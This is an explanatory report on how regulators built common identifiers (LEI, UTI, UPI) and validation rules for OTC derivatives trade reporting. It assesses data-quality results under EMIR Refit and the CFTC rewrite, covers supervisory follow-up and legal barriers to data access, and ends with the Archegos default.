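Suppose a central bank wants to know how much protection a bank called Alpha has sold against default by one government. It searches three repositories and finds three records.

| Repository | Seller | Trade code | Product | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Alpha Bank SA | 7741 | Credit default swap | $40 million |
| Paris | Banque Alpha | FR-203 | CDS | $40 million |
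| Singapore | Alpha Securities | S-88 | Credit derivative | $25 million |

The first two records may describe one trade or two. Alpha Securities may be a subsidiary of the bank or an unrelated company with a similar name. Depending on the answers, the total is $40 million, $65 million, $80 million or $105 million. The "credit derivative" in Singapore may also be a different product that does not belong in the sum. A shared trade code would show whether the first two records are duplicates, firm codes with ownership data would identify the sellers, and a product code would identify what they sold.

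The FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), a consultation draft, says that without a UTI, an analyst can treat records with the same parties, terms and time as duplicates and accept some errors. This is impossible if a repository removes all the party codes to protect confidentiality. The draft's alternative is to replace each firm's code with a pseudonym that stays the same across all repositories, so that an analyst can add up a firm's trades without knowing its name.

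The study compared three ways to bring the data together: a central database, a central index that fetched records from the repositories when needed, and continued collection by each authority for itself. The final version strongly favored the first two, but all three needed common identifiers. According to The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation*, the Futures and Options Association, an industry group, objected to discussing methods before the FSB had defined the purpose of a global total. That was a reasonable objection to a new central database but a weaker one to the identifiers, which an investigator needs even to add up one bank's trades from two repositories.

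### Firms: the Legal Entity Identifier

G20 leaders endorsed the LEI in June 2012. The code has 20 letters and digits, and the last two are check digits, which let a computer detect most typing errors. To calculate them, the issuer replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on), adds two zeros at the end, divides the result by 97 and subtracts the remainder from 98.

For an invented short code, AB12, the conversion gives 10111200. Dividing by 97 leaves 17, so the check digits are 81 and the full code is AB1281. A correct code always leaves a remainder of 1. If a clerk swaps two digits and types AB2181, the number becomes 10112181, which leaves 28, so the computer can reject the code. The check does not catch the error if the clerk selects another company's valid code.

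The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) describes how the system works. A firm applies to one of 33 issuers, which include business registries, stock exchanges and numbering agencies. The issuer checks the firm's name, address and other details against a reliable source, such as a business register. The Global LEI Foundation, a non-profit that the FSB set up in 2014, accredits the issuers and publishes all the codes in one free database. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of more than 70 public authorities, supervises the foundation.

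Firms fund the system through a registration fee and an annual renewal fee. In 2016 the three largest issuers charged between $160 and $219 for a new code. By 2019 firms in almost every jurisdiction could get one for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less, of which $11 went to the foundation. Firms can move their code to a cheaper issuer, which probably helped bring prices down.

**Ownership.** A code for each company does not show that Alpha Securities belongs to Alpha Bank. Firms are therefore also asked to name their direct and ultimate parents, the companies that include them in their consolidated accounts. By 2019 the database held about 150,000 parent relationships. But in 56% of the ultimate-parent relationships, the parent had no LEI, often because it did not trade anything that required one. Some firms also withheld the information as confidential. The gap matters most when a large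 group gets into financial trouble, because supervisors then need to add up what all its subsidiaries owe.

**Lapsed codes.** An LEI lapses if the firm does not renew it each year. A lapsed LEI still identifies the firm, but nobody has recently confirmed the details in its record. If a firm changes its name without updating its record, an issuer may give it a second code by mistake. After a merger, it may be unclear which code still applies. In January 2019 the renewal rate was 93% in India, 76% in Germany, 52% in the UK and 46% in the US.

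Lapsed codes were much rarer in derivatives reports. ESMA told the FSB that less than 1% of the LEIs for either counterparty in EU derivatives reports had lapsed. EU rules required firms that had to report derivatives to renew their codes, whereas many other holders had needed a code once and had little reason to keep paying for it.

Voluntary adoption of legal entity identifiers (LEIs) had little effect. The FSB found that the number of LEIs rose markedly when EU reporting rules took effect, including those of MiFID II, a law on investment services that applied from January 2018. Under MiFID II, an investment firm could not carry out a reportable trade for a client that was eligible for an LEI but did not have one. Regulators had no direct authority over millions of clients, but they supervised the investment firms, which would lose business if their clients had no LEIs. ESMA recommended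 that other rules use the same method. One weakness was that investment firms did not have to make sure their clients renewed their LEIs.

### Trades: the Unique Transaction Identifier

Firms register for an LEI once, but every new trade needs its own UTI, usually within a day. CPMI-IOSCO, the joint work of a committee of central banks and the international organisation of securities regulators, doubted that any central body could issue so many. It also asked whether both counterparties could calculate the same code independently, but nobody proposed a workable formula. A formula based on the parties, date and amount would produce two codes for one trade if one party entered the wrong amount, and it would give two identical trades on the same day the same code.

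CPMI-IOSCO's *Harmonisation of the Unique Transaction Identifier* (2017) therefore lets many organisations create codes, but only one for each trade. A UTI starts with the creator's LEI, followed by a value of up to 32 capital letters and digits. Because no two organisations share an LEI, the code is unique without a central register as long as the creator never reuses a value. Company A could create a shared action identifier for the freight order from the first section in the same way, by combining its own code with a new number and passing the result to B and C.

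The guidance sets out 13 questions to decide who creates the code. The swap between the bank in Paris and the insurer in Munich shows how they work. In this example, the two firms agreed the swap by telephone and confirmed it on paper, and their national rules treat them alike.

1. Is a central counterparty one of the two parties? No. If it were, it would create the code.
2. Is one party acting as a clearing member, a firm that deals directly with a central counterparty? No.
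3. Did the firms trade on a platform? No. If they had, the platform would create the code.
4. Do the reporting rules of more than one jurisdiction apply? No, both firms report under EU rules.
5. Do both firms have to report? Yes, so the next question is number 6.
6. Did an electronic confirmation service handle the trade, and can it create a UTI in time? No.
7. Do the rules assign the task according to each firm's regulatory status? No, so the firms skip to question 11.
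11. Have the firms agreed who will create the code? No.
12. Is there an electronic confirmation service? This repeats question 6 for firms that reach this point by another route, and the answer is still no.
13. Do all reports of the trade have to go to a single repository that can create the code? No, because each firm may choose its own.

Under the guidance, the firms then break the tie by writing their LEIs backwards. The firm whose reversed LEI comes first in alphabetical and numerical order creates the code. If the bank's LEI ends in 47 and the insurer's in 29, the reversed LEIs begin with 74 and 92, so the bank creates the code. Reversing the LEIs probably makes the choice fairer, since the first few characters of an LEI identify its issuer, and sorting by them would favour the customers of some issuers over others.

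Questions 8 and 9 cover rules that depend on status, such as a rule that a dealer creates the code when it trades with a customer. Question 10 covers cross-border trades. If the insurer were in New York, the firms would follow the UTI rules of whichever jurisdiction had the earlier reporting deadline. This lets countries keep different deadlines and still agree on who creates the code.

The order of the questions mostly follows a principle that CPMI-IOSCO calls "first touch", under which the task goes to the first organisation that could reasonably do it. A trading platform knows about a trade before anyone reports it and can send the code to both sides automatically. The tie-breaker always produces an answer, but the bank still has to send the code to the insurer in time. The method also fails if the firms answer a question differently, for example if the insurer believes they had an agreement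 and the bank does not.

The guidance also specifies when a trade needs a new code. The swap keeps its UTI when a firm updates the swap's value, corrects an error or ends the swap early. If the bank transfers its side to another bank, the new contract gets a new UTI because one counterparty has changed. The same happens when a central counterparty takes over the trade. CPMI-IOSCO decided to record the link between the old and new contracts in a separate field to keep the code simple.

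The FSB's *Governance arrangements for the unique transaction identifier (UTI)* (2017) gave the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) responsibility for the format and recommended that jurisdictions adopt the UTI by the end of 2020. Firms already handled transaction codes every day and saw no need to charge for them, so the FSB decided that UTIs should be free.

### Products: the Unique Product Identifier

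The UPI is a short code that points to a description in a central database, called the reference data library. The description for the swap between the bank and the insurer would list it as an interest rate swap in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays Euribor, both in euros. It would leave out terms specific to the trade, such as the 3% rate, the €100 million and the end date. A five-year swap of €20 million at 2.5% between two other firms would have the same UPI if the other features matched.

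The UPI would have prevented one of the errors in the earlier pension fund example, where three dealers gave the same dollar rate three different names. All three would have reported the same code. A supervisor can also search the descriptions behind the codes, as an FSB consultation paper (2018) explained, and so could find every product that depends on Euribor, including options.

Everyone who trades a product has to use the same code for it, so the method for creating UTIs would not work for product codes. If the Paris bank invented a code, a bank in Tokyo would not know it. Two competing issuers could also give the same product different codes. CPMI-IOSCO's guidance of September 2017 allowed for several issuers, but the FSB (2019) chose one, the Derivatives Service Bureau (DSB), a company based in the UK.

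A sole issuer could charge high prices or restrict access to the data. In its 2014 draft, the FSB had already called for a product code that everyone could use and redistribute freely, with a role for public authorities in its governance. The DSB says it works on a cost-recovery basis (DSB (2021)). The FSB's *Governance arrangements for the UPI* (2019) gave oversight to the Regulatory Oversight Committee, which already supervised the LEI. The committee's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) set out its relationship with the DSB.

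Product descriptions also depend on other identifiers. To describe an option on a company's shares, a firm has to identify the shares, and data suppliers use different codes for them. The DSB opened a test system in April 2023 and later extended it to accept more than one kind of code for the underlying asset, as WatersTechnology's *Derivatives Service Bureau allows alternative identifiers for OTC derivatives UPI* reports. Firms began to report UPIs in 2024, according to WatersTechnology's *Best reference data initiative*, more than six years after the guidance.

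### The critical data elements

Two reports of the same trade can have the right firm, trade and product codes but show different amounts or dates. In April 2018 CPMI-IOSCO published guidance on the other important fields, called critical data elements. It gave a definition, a format and the allowed values for each one. Dates begin with the year, then month and day, and times are in universal time. An amount must include a standard currency code. The list also covers prices, valuations, collateral and whether a trade has been cleared through a central counterparty.

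Some of the definitions solved problems that a standard format could not. European firms had struggled to decide who was the "buyer" of an interest rate swap. Under the new guidance, the reporting firm instead states whether it pays or receives each stream of payments. The bank in Paris reports that it pays the fixed rate and receives Euribor, and the insurer reports the reverse, so a repository can compare the two reports. The list also includes the UTI of any earlier contract that a trade replaced. The UTI guidance had left that link to a separate field.

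The guidance set out how regulators should define a field if they chose to require it. Countries could still choose different fields, so one could collect collateral data that another did not.

### Why the codes took so long

The FSB asked for global guidance on trade and product codes only in 2014, after firms in the US and the EU had started reporting.

| Step | UTI | UPI |
|---|---|---|
| FSB requests guidance | September 2014 | September 2014 |
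| CPMI-IOSCO publishes guidance | February 2017 | September 2017 |
| FSB settles governance | December 2017 | October 2019 |
| FSB's target date for use | End of 2020 | Third quarter of 2022 |
| US rules require the code | December 2022 | January 2024 |
| EU rules require the global version | April 2024 | April 2024 |

The UTI and UPI each took about two and a half to three years to design. Bringing them into use after the guidance came out took roughly twice as long or more. The FSB spent two of the years after the UPI guidance choosing an issuer and an overseer. The UTI needed no sole issuer and its governance was ready within ten months, but the US still missed the target by about two years and the EU by more than three. International guidance is not binding, so each regulator had to write it into its own rules, and firms then had to change their systems.

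Costs were a bigger obstacle for the LEI. Supervisors and large banks get most of the benefit from a global code, but every small company that needs one pays for it each year. Many countries already had cheap or free codes for companies. Switzerland decided against making the LEI universal because its own business number was free and many existing systems relied on that number. In the FSB review, only about half of the 101 rules that mentioned the LEI required any of the firms they covered to get one.

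National versions of the codes also caused problems. US rules had created a Unique Swap Identifier and EU rules a trade ID, so a trade between New York and Paris could have both. Product codes still differ in places. The EU uses the ISIN, an older code for securities, for derivatives that trade on European venues, while US reports use the UPI. The DSB issues both codes for OTC derivatives, which makes it easier to translate between them.

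CPMI-IOSCO advised regulators not to make firms replace UTIs they had created under earlier rules, so old trades kept their codes. This avoided a large and risky change, because if only one counterparty replaced its code, two reports that had matched would no longer do so. But it also means that mismatched codes on long-running swaps remain unless the two firms correct them.

### What improved

The LEI has been in use the longest. In the EU's first year of reporting, researchers at the European Central Bank found valid codes for the other counterparty in only about 75% of trades. By 2019, more than 1.4 million organisations had an LEI, and the EU and US told the FSB that LEIs identified both counterparties in at least 96% of new OTC derivatives trades, measured by notional amount.

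The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is by amount and the second is by number of trades. If 75 trades of €100 million have a code and 25 trades of €1 million do not, coverage is 75% by number but 99.7% by amount. The figure by amount is still useful for measuring large risks, which depend mostly on large trades. Coverage was weaker in some other countries. In Mexico, LEIs identified nearly all the reporting firms but less than half of their counterparties by amount.

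Authorities also described tasks that the code had made easier. ESMA tests whether central counterparties could survive the failure of their largest members. The tests covered about 900 clearing members, and ESMA said LEIs had greatly improved its ability to recognise the same firm at several central counterparties. The Bank of Russia used LEIs to find the foreign subsidiaries of Russian companies after searches by name had proved unreliable. These authorities support the LEI and gave no error rates from before and after its adoption, so their accounts are better evidence that the code is useful than of how much it helped.

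The effect of the UTI and UPI is harder to measure. Finadium's *The Financial Stability Board (FSB) on progress with OTC Derivatives Trade Repositories* (2015) reports that in July 2015 the FSB linked poor data quality to the lack of both codes. But when the EU introduced the global versions in April 2024, it changed the schema and the validation rules on the same day, and any of these changes could raise the share of reports that pair. A fairer test would compare new trades with older ones still open in the same repository, once firms have moved both to the new schema, because only the new trades have codes created under the global rules.

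## 2018 to 2026: validation rules and rewritten schemas

Regulators adopted the new codes and definitions by rewriting their reporting rules. The CFTC's rewrite took effect in December 2022 and the EU's, known as EMIR Refit, on 29 April 2024. Both replaced the loose formats of the first rules with fixed definitions and required repositories to check the reports they received.

### The US and EU rewrites

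Before rewriting the rules, the CFTC reviewed which fields it had a use for. It then defined each field in line with the international guidance and ordered repositories to validate reports. According to *CFTC's Swap Data Rewrite Goes Live* (Basar, 2022), the CFTC was the first regulator to build the harmonised definitions into its rules.

Firms can also no longer send all the terms of a swap every day, and now send only the changes. This reduces the number of messages, but one lost message can leave the repository with the wrong terms until someone notices.

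The rules even had to specify a time zone for the date of a trade. The CFTC had proposed US Eastern Time. A swap agreed in New York at 9 p.m. on a Monday in January would then have been dated Monday in the US and Tuesday in Europe, where repositories use UTC. Firms objected that they would have to convert between three time zones, and the CFTC dropped the proposal.

Dealers now have until the end of the next business day to report, whereas the old rules required reports as soon as technologically practicable. The CFTC accepted slightly older data in the hope of fewer mistakes. The start date moved from May to December 2022 to give firms more time, according to The TRADE's *CFTC goes live with amended swap rules*. In September the CFTC (2022) was still changing 14 of the fields, and a year after the launch it proposed more changes in *Real-Time Public Reporting Requirements and Swap Data Recordkeeping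 and Reporting Requirements* (2023).

The EU took longer. ESMA's *2023 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2024) dates the draft standards to December 2020 and their publication in the EU's official journal to October 2022, after which firms had 18 months to prepare. ESMA wrote a single set of schemas, validation rules and reconciliation tolerances for all repositories, whereas in the US each repository sets its own validation procedures within the CFTC's requirements. Firms also had to send their reports as ISO 20022 messages in XML, a text format that labels each value, so the same format was now used all the way from the firm to the supervisor.

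### Layers of checks

A repository checks a message in stages. DTCC's *Message Validation and Exception Management* lists four: its format, the sender's authority to report, its logic and completeness, and its compliance with the jurisdiction's rules. If a message fails any stage, the repository returns it to the sender with a rejection notice. Reconciliation and plausibility checks come later and require more information. The table shows how six kinds of check apply to the €100 million swap between the bank in Paris and the insurer in Munich.

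| Check | Faulty report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The notional amount is "100 million" instead of 100000000 | Rejection |
| Allowed values | The currency is "EUX", which has three letters like a real code but does not exist | Rejection |
| Consistency between fields | The swap has not gone through a central counterparty, but the report names one | Rejection |
| Life-cycle order | The bank changes the notional amount a week after reporting that the swap has ended | Rejection |
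| Reconciliation | The bank and the insurer both say that they pay the fixed rate | Acceptance, then a notice to both firms |
| Plausibility | The bank enters a notional amount of €100 trillion | Acceptance with a warning |

A computer can check the format from the message alone, but to check the life-cycle order it needs the earlier messages about the same swap. A plausibility check depends on what is normal for that kind of firm and contract. An unusual value may be true, so it makes sense for the repository to keep the report and ask questions. If it rejected every unusual report, supervisors would not see the trades they most need to see.

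### Errors that pass every check

Two reports copied from the same faulty source pass all six checks. For example, a broker might tell both firms that the fixed rate is 3.2% when they agreed on 3%. If the insurer's counterparty were in New York instead of Paris, there would be no second EU report, so the insurer could enter €110 million instead of €100 million without causing a mismatch.

ESMA's own tests have gaps too. *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) defines a missing valuation as one where the field is blank or zero. A firm that entered one cent for every swap and updated the date each day would pass the tests for both missing and outdated valuations.

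In early 2023, ESMA found records of about 1 million open contracts for difference at a single firm. These contracts pay out the change in an asset's price and are popular with small investors. The firm's records made up about 12% of all such records in the EU, with a total notional amount of around €170 billion. They were already in the repositories' daily reports. ESMA's staff thought the number implausible and told the national supervisor, and the firm then confirmed that the values were wrong. When ESMA treated outliers in the data, it removed almost all of the notional amounts reported for some brokers.

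Repositories can also make mistakes after they accept a report, and checks on incoming reports cannot catch these. ESMA compared the records that a sample of authorities received with those they were entitled to see. The repositories had sent about 18.5 million extra records and left out about 584,000.

### Data quality since 2024

When EMIR Refit took effect, repositories rejected about 20% of the records they received. By February 2025 the rejection rate had fallen to between 1% and 2.5%, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data*. That was roughly the same as the 1.4% average before the change, although firms were now reporting under new rules. ESMA wants the rate close to zero.

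Rejections of whole files, which happen when the XML is malformed, fell from 0.23% at launch to 0.0047%. Firms therefore learned the format quickly, and most of the remaining rejections were caused by the data in the files.

For the quality of the reports that repositories accepted, the table combines three of ESMA's annual reports.

| Share of open derivatives | Before Refit (December 2023) | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
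|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades without a report from both sides | 11.5% (older method) | 34% | 20.5% | 10–12% |
| Unpaired reports | – | About 30% | – | 10–12% |
| Outdated valuations | 7.4% | 25% | 16% | Under 5% |
| Missing valuations | 12.2% | – | 12.6% | About 10% |
| Missing or implausible end dates | 10–16% (range over several years) | 11% | Just over 10% | About 2% |

Nearly every figure improved a great deal from mid-2024, but the gains are smaller when measured from December 2023, because the launch made the data worse. Some repositories had not finished important functions in time, including the exchange of reports with other repositories, so some reports may have gone unmatched through no fault of the firms.

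The first row is hard to compare across the launch because ESMA changed its method. The old indicator compared how many trades two firms each reported with the other and measured the difference. The new one is defined to count trades that only one side has reported. Suppose two firms each report 100 trades, but 20 of each firm's trades have no match in the other's reports. The old method gives 0%, and the new one gives 20%. A rate of 10% to 12% under the new method may therefore be better than 11.5% under the old one. In ESMA's simulation for 2021, about 40% of reports were unpaired, which also suggests a real improvement over the longer period.

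End dates improved most clearly, as the share of open derivatives with no end date, or with one more than 51 years away, fell to about 2% after moving between 10% and 16% for years without a trend. Missing valuations, which improved least, rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to around 10%, and ESMA still calls them elevated. The figures for missing and outdated valuations are best read together, because a swap with no valuation probably has no valuation date either and so isn't counted as outdated.

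ESMA's dashboard includes an indicator for reports whose terms do not match, but its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give no result for derivatives. The public can see that far more reports are now paired with the other party's report, but not how often the two agree on the amount.

### Old trades

On launch day, 12 million open derivatives, or about 36% of the total, were in the old format and would remain open for more than 180 days. Firms had until October 2024 to report them again with the new mandatory fields. They updated many at the start, fewer over the summer and more again before the deadline. By February 2025, 2% of the 12 million, or roughly 240,000, were still in the old format. Many of these were cross-border trades, for which the reporting rules are harder to enforce because several supervisors may have to act.

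Firms could fill in a new field years after agreeing a swap because its terms remain in the contract. A company cannot do the same for an AI agent's action if nobody recorded the tool call at the time.

### How supervisors followed up errors

ESMA calculates its indicators every month. When a result is poor enough to need action, ESMA identifies the firms responsible for at least 1% of all the incorrect reports in the EU and passes their details to the national supervisors. No more than 100 firms can reach that share on any one indicator, so the supervisors get a short list. But a small firm can get every report wrong without appearing on it.

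In the latest round, ESMA asked 18 national supervisors to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. By ESMA's count, about 184,000 counterparties reported derivatives in 2025, so the supervisors had to contact fewer than one in 2,000. A year later, firms had at least halved the number of wrong records for 149 of the 228 problems (65%). Halving counts as a success even if many errors remain, as when a firm goes from 400,000 wrong records to 200,000.

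ESMA attributes this largely to the follow-up. That is plausible, but the figures have no comparison group. Supervisors picked the firms with the most errors, and some of them would probably have improved anyway as they got used to the new format. ESMA could test this by comparing firms just above the 1% threshold with firms just below it, which supervisors did not call.

An earlier round in 2023 had weaker results. Supervisors contacted 73 firms about 169 problems, and after about four months, firms had at least halved the errors in roughly 37 cases. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference, since a bank may need months to change and test its software.

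National supervisors also had their own methods, which ESMA's *Follow-up Report to the Peer Review* (2024) describes. Ireland's supervisor requires selected firms to rerun the failed tests themselves and explain the results every quarter. Germany's sends a "last warning" to firms that have neither found nor fixed their systematic errors, and can then start formal proceedings.

### The duty to correct errors

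US rules require only one report per trade, so the CFTC needed another way to find wrong values. It requires the reporting firm to compare all its open swaps with the repository's records at least once every 30 days, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Overhauls Swaps Reporting Rules* (2020). The firm must correct any error within seven business days or notify the CFTC's staff. The CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020) requires the repository to provide a way to make the comparison.

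This comparison would catch the error if a dealer had $50 million in its books but reported 50. It would not catch an amount that is also wrong in the dealer's books, because the dealer's customer takes no part in it. Firms already had a duty to keep their data accurate. CFTC staff pointed out that this duty dated from the 2012 rules, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Reminds Swap Parties to Correct Errors in Trade Reporting*. The rewrite added a timetable and a specific comparison to make.

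In the EU, firms must tell their national supervisor about significant reporting problems, including errors that would pass a repository's checks. This matters because only the firm may know about a mistake in its own software.

### Fines

EU fines for bad derivatives reports are small. Supervisors took seven measures in 2023, with fines totaling €342,705, and two in 2024, including only one fine, of €90,000. Larger individual fines include €500,000 for a French investment firm in 2020, which also covered other breaches, and €192,500 for an investment fund in Ireland in 2023.

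British and American regulators have fined large banks far more. In 2017 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Merrill Lynch International £34.5 million, about 50p per transaction, for failing to report 68.5 million exchange-traded derivative transactions. In September 2023 the CFTC ordered Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America to pay more than $50 million in total for swap reporting failures and other violations.

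Fines probably did little to improve the EU's data in recent years, since they fell while the data got better. The threat of a fine may still make firms respond when a supervisor contacts them. ESMA found no clear relationship between how often national supervisors imposed penalties for bad data and the size of the markets they oversee, so a firm's risk of a penalty seems to depend partly on where it is based.

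### Reporting rules as shared code

Even with one schema, each bank has to work out how the rules apply to its own trades and write software to fill in the fields. Two banks can interpret the same rule differently, so their reports don't match. ISDA has tried to solve this with a shared data model and code.

The Common Domain Model, which ISDA first published in 2018, is a standard description of derivatives that computers can process. It represents the swap between the bank and the insurer as two parties and two payment streams, one fixed and one floating. It also describes events. If the parties reduce the notional amount to €80 million, the model applies the change to the existing swap and produces the new version.

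Digital Regulatory Reporting is a set of programs that turn a trade in this form into a regulatory report. Firms agree on what a rule means, and ISDA then publishes their interpretation as code that anyone can inspect. To report the fixed rate, for example, the code finds the fixed stream of payments, reads its rate and writes it in the format the regulator requires. If the regulator changes the rule, ISDA can update the code once instead of every bank updating its own.

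The first version of ISDA's code covered the CFTC's rewritten reporting rules, and the French bank BNP Paribas used it from the launch in December 2022. ISDA later added EMIR Refit and other countries' rules. A bank can also start more cheaply by running the code alongside its own software and investigating any differences.

A large bank has used the code, which shows that it can handle real trades under a real deadline. Finding out whether it makes reports more accurate would require comparing error rates between firms that use it and firms that don't. Adoption is voluntary, and each bank still has to translate its own records into the model and can introduce new mistakes when it does.

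Shared code, like any shared source, also makes matching less effective at catching errors, because a bug puts the same wrong value in both reports. The same could happen with AI agents if companies A, B and C in the freight order all used one logging library. An error in shared code is easier to fix, because one correction reaches everyone, but someone has to find it first without relying on matching.

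### How much each measure can claim

ESMA names standard formats and methods, above all the single XML template, as a key reason for the improvement. The template surely made reports easier to combine, but it was already in force in mid-2024, when the figures were at or near their worst, so it cannot by itself explain the improvement over the next 18 months. The same is true of the rules as a whole, which stayed stable during 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data*. That stability may have helped by giving firms time to fix their software without preparing for another change.

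The new trade code, the global UTI, has a similar problem. Every new trade needed one from the first day, yet in mid-2024 about half of the reports of new trades were not paired with a report from the other party. To pair their reports, firms still had to send each other the code correctly and on time. The unpaired share fell below 20% by late 2025, though some of the fall may reflect repairs at the repositories.

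The evidence that follow-up by supervisors helped is stronger because some of it predates EMIR Refit. By ESMA's older method, the difference in the number of trades that firms reported against each other fell from 26.1% in September 2021 to 11.5% in December 2023. Late valuations fell from 43.2% in September 2019 to 7.4% in December 2023. ESMA began sending national supervisors details of the worst errors under a new framework in November 2020, and the schema did not change fundamentally until 2024. Other causes may have contributed, including UK firms leaving the data and early preparations for the new rules.

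End dates also suggest that follow-up helps. They had not improved eight months after the launch, when ESMA referred the firms with the most errors to national supervisors and predicted an improvement. The share of bad dates then fell from just over 10% to about 2% within a year. Missing valuations were part of the same exercise, but they doubled before they fell.

The schema and the codes probably made it possible to find and correct many errors, and the calls to a few dozen firms probably prompted much of the correction. ESMA could estimate the two effects better if it published separate results for firms that supervisors contacted and firms they did not, and for trades made before and after April 2024.

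## 2015 to 2026: what supervisors did with the data and what it cost

An accurate report is of little use to an authority that is not allowed to read it. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that laws in many countries kept counterparties' names out of the repositories or prevented authorities from reading the data in them.

### Reports without names

Suppose a bank in New York agrees to a swap with a foreign company. US rules require the bank to report the company's name, but client confidentiality law in the company's country may forbid it. Regulators in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the US let firms leave out the name in such cases, a practice called masking. A supervisor can still see that the bank has the swap, but cannot add it to the company's other swaps or work out which banks would lose money if the company failed.

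ISDA told the CFTC that this conflict could arise with counterparties from 20 jurisdictions, including China, France, Singapore and Switzerland. Some of the barriers were probably weaker than firms feared. France told the FSB that its blocking statute, a criminal law that restricts handing over evidence for foreign legal proceedings, did not apply to routine reports to a repository. Some regulators had allowed masking based on firms' statements about foreign law, without checking them.

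In many countries a firm could name its counterparty if the counterparty agreed. Some firms could get standing consent, where one signature covered all future trades, while others had to ask again for every trade, which took more effort.

### Repositories that authorities could not read

In India and China, only the central bank could read the detailed data. US law let other authorities read a repository directly only if they promised to indemnify the repository and the CFTC, which meant covering their legal costs if someone sued over the data. Many public bodies cannot make such an open-ended promise. When the FSB published its review, no other authority, US or foreign, had access to the data firms reported under US rules.

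Firms in Canada reported to repositories in the US. Canada's securities regulators could read those reports, but the Bank of Canada could not read them directly without giving the indemnity, even though they described Canadian trades.

The EU's own condition was that a country with its own repositories had to sign an international agreement with the EU before that country's authorities could read EU data directly. Some US agencies replied that such an agreement would count as a treaty, which they might not have the power to sign. The two largest reporting systems were therefore closed to each other's supervisors.

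An authority could also ask a repository's foreign regulator to pass on the data. Many countries' laws allowed this, but the FSB found no case in which an authority had obtained data this way, and several countries said that nobody had asked, so the law was evidently not the only obstacle. Authorities still struggling to use their own data had little reason to request more.

FSB members agreed to remove the barriers to reporting and create a legal basis for access by June 2018, and to end masking of new trades by the end of 2018. The US Congress repealed the indemnity rule in December 2015. By November 2018, 22 of the FSB's 25 member jurisdictions had followed the recommendations on barriers to reporting, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB report on trade reporting legal barriers recommendations* (2018).

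Foreign data remained harder to get. *Central banks and trade repositories derivatives data* (Serena Garralda and Tissot, 2018) reports a survey of 50 central banks for a committee of the Bank for International Settlements. Most had fairly good access to detailed records in their own jurisdiction, but foreign repositories often required special permission and provided only totals. About a fifth of the central banks had no access to any repository data.

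### Cleaning the records

*Shedding light on dark markets* (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016) was the first analysis of the EU-wide data, done for the European Systemic Risk Board. By the end of 2015 the EU's six repositories had processed 27 billion records. Their files differed in number, content and structure, so the researchers used only those from DTCC, the largest repository, which by itself sent regulators more than 40 files a day. They used a single day's trade state report, for 2 November 2015, which EU law did not yet require repositories to produce. Without it, the researchers would have had to rebuild each contract from every message about it since 2014.

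Even a single day's file contains many duplicates. Suppose two banks agree a €100 million swap and pass it to a central counterparty, which replaces it with two contracts, one with each bank. Both parties to each contract have to report it, so one agreement produces four reports with a combined notional amount of €400 million. To find the size of the original trade, a researcher has to recognise that all four reports come from it, and some of them may be in another repository.

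Trades between two companies in the same group need different treatment because they do not change what the group owes to outsiders. Firms were supposed to mark such trades, but Abad and colleagues also looked up who owned each company in a commercial database. They excluded some records from their final dataset, such as those without an LEI for the other party, and added them back only to compare totals.

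The cleaned data contained interest rate derivatives with a notional amount of €247 trillion. This was 70% of the global total of €353 trillion reported by the BIS, which surveys about 70 large dealers worldwide. The equivalent ratios were 73% for credit derivatives and 61% for foreign exchange. These ratios suggest that the cleaned totals were of the right order of magnitude, but they are not market shares, because the EU data included trades between small firms that the BIS survey missed, and the survey included trades outside the EU.

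A mistake at one repository could still distort figures for the whole market. DTCC's share of foreign exchange derivatives averaged 66% from January to August 2016 but was above 75% in July and August. Most of the increase came from another repository, UnaVista, correcting its own published total sharply downward in June.

The researchers found that banks' interest rate derivatives gain value when rates rise, while those of insurers and pension funds lose value. They also found that dealers had very large gross positions but small net ones. Before 2014, nobody could have calculated this for the whole EU from individual contracts.

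Two years later, 80% of the central banks in the 2018 survey still had to make substantial efforts to check data quality, according to Central Banking's *BIS committee finds inadequacies in derivatives data*. Serena Garralda and Tissot list dealing with double reporting, extreme values and missing values among the main cleaning tasks. The size of the datasets did not seem to be a major obstacle. The hardest records to combine were those where firms had reported different values for the same trade to different repositories.

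By 2015, many authorities had used the data mainly to find out who was failing to report and to decide which derivatives should go through central counterparties. By 2018, authorities were using it for a wide range of tasks, according to the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2018). Using the data in a crisis is harder, because an authority then needs the right records within days.

### Archegos

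Archegos Capital Management, a US family office (a firm that invests one family's money), made large bets on a few companies' shares through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares so it doesn't lose money if the price rises.

Suppose the client deposits €100 million with the bank for a swap on €500 million of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, the client gains €50 million, half its deposit. If they fall by 30%, it owes €150 million. If it cannot pay, the bank keeps the deposit, sells the shares and loses €50 million, or more if its own sales push the price down. Archegos had swaps like this with several banks, and on 26 March 2021 it could not pay. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

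ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) describes who could see what before the default.

| Observer | What it could see in early 2021 |
|---|---|
| Each bank | Its own swaps with Archegos |
| ESMA | Archegos's swaps with EU banks, but no longer those with UK banks |
| US regulators | No repository reports of swaps on single shares, because the duty to report them began only in November 2021 |
| Other investors | Large shareholdings of the banks, but not the swaps behind them |

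Archegos was also exempt from the reporting rules for hedge funds, because it was a family office and family offices do not usually manage outsiders' money. US law required investors to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a company, but swaps did not count towards the 5%.

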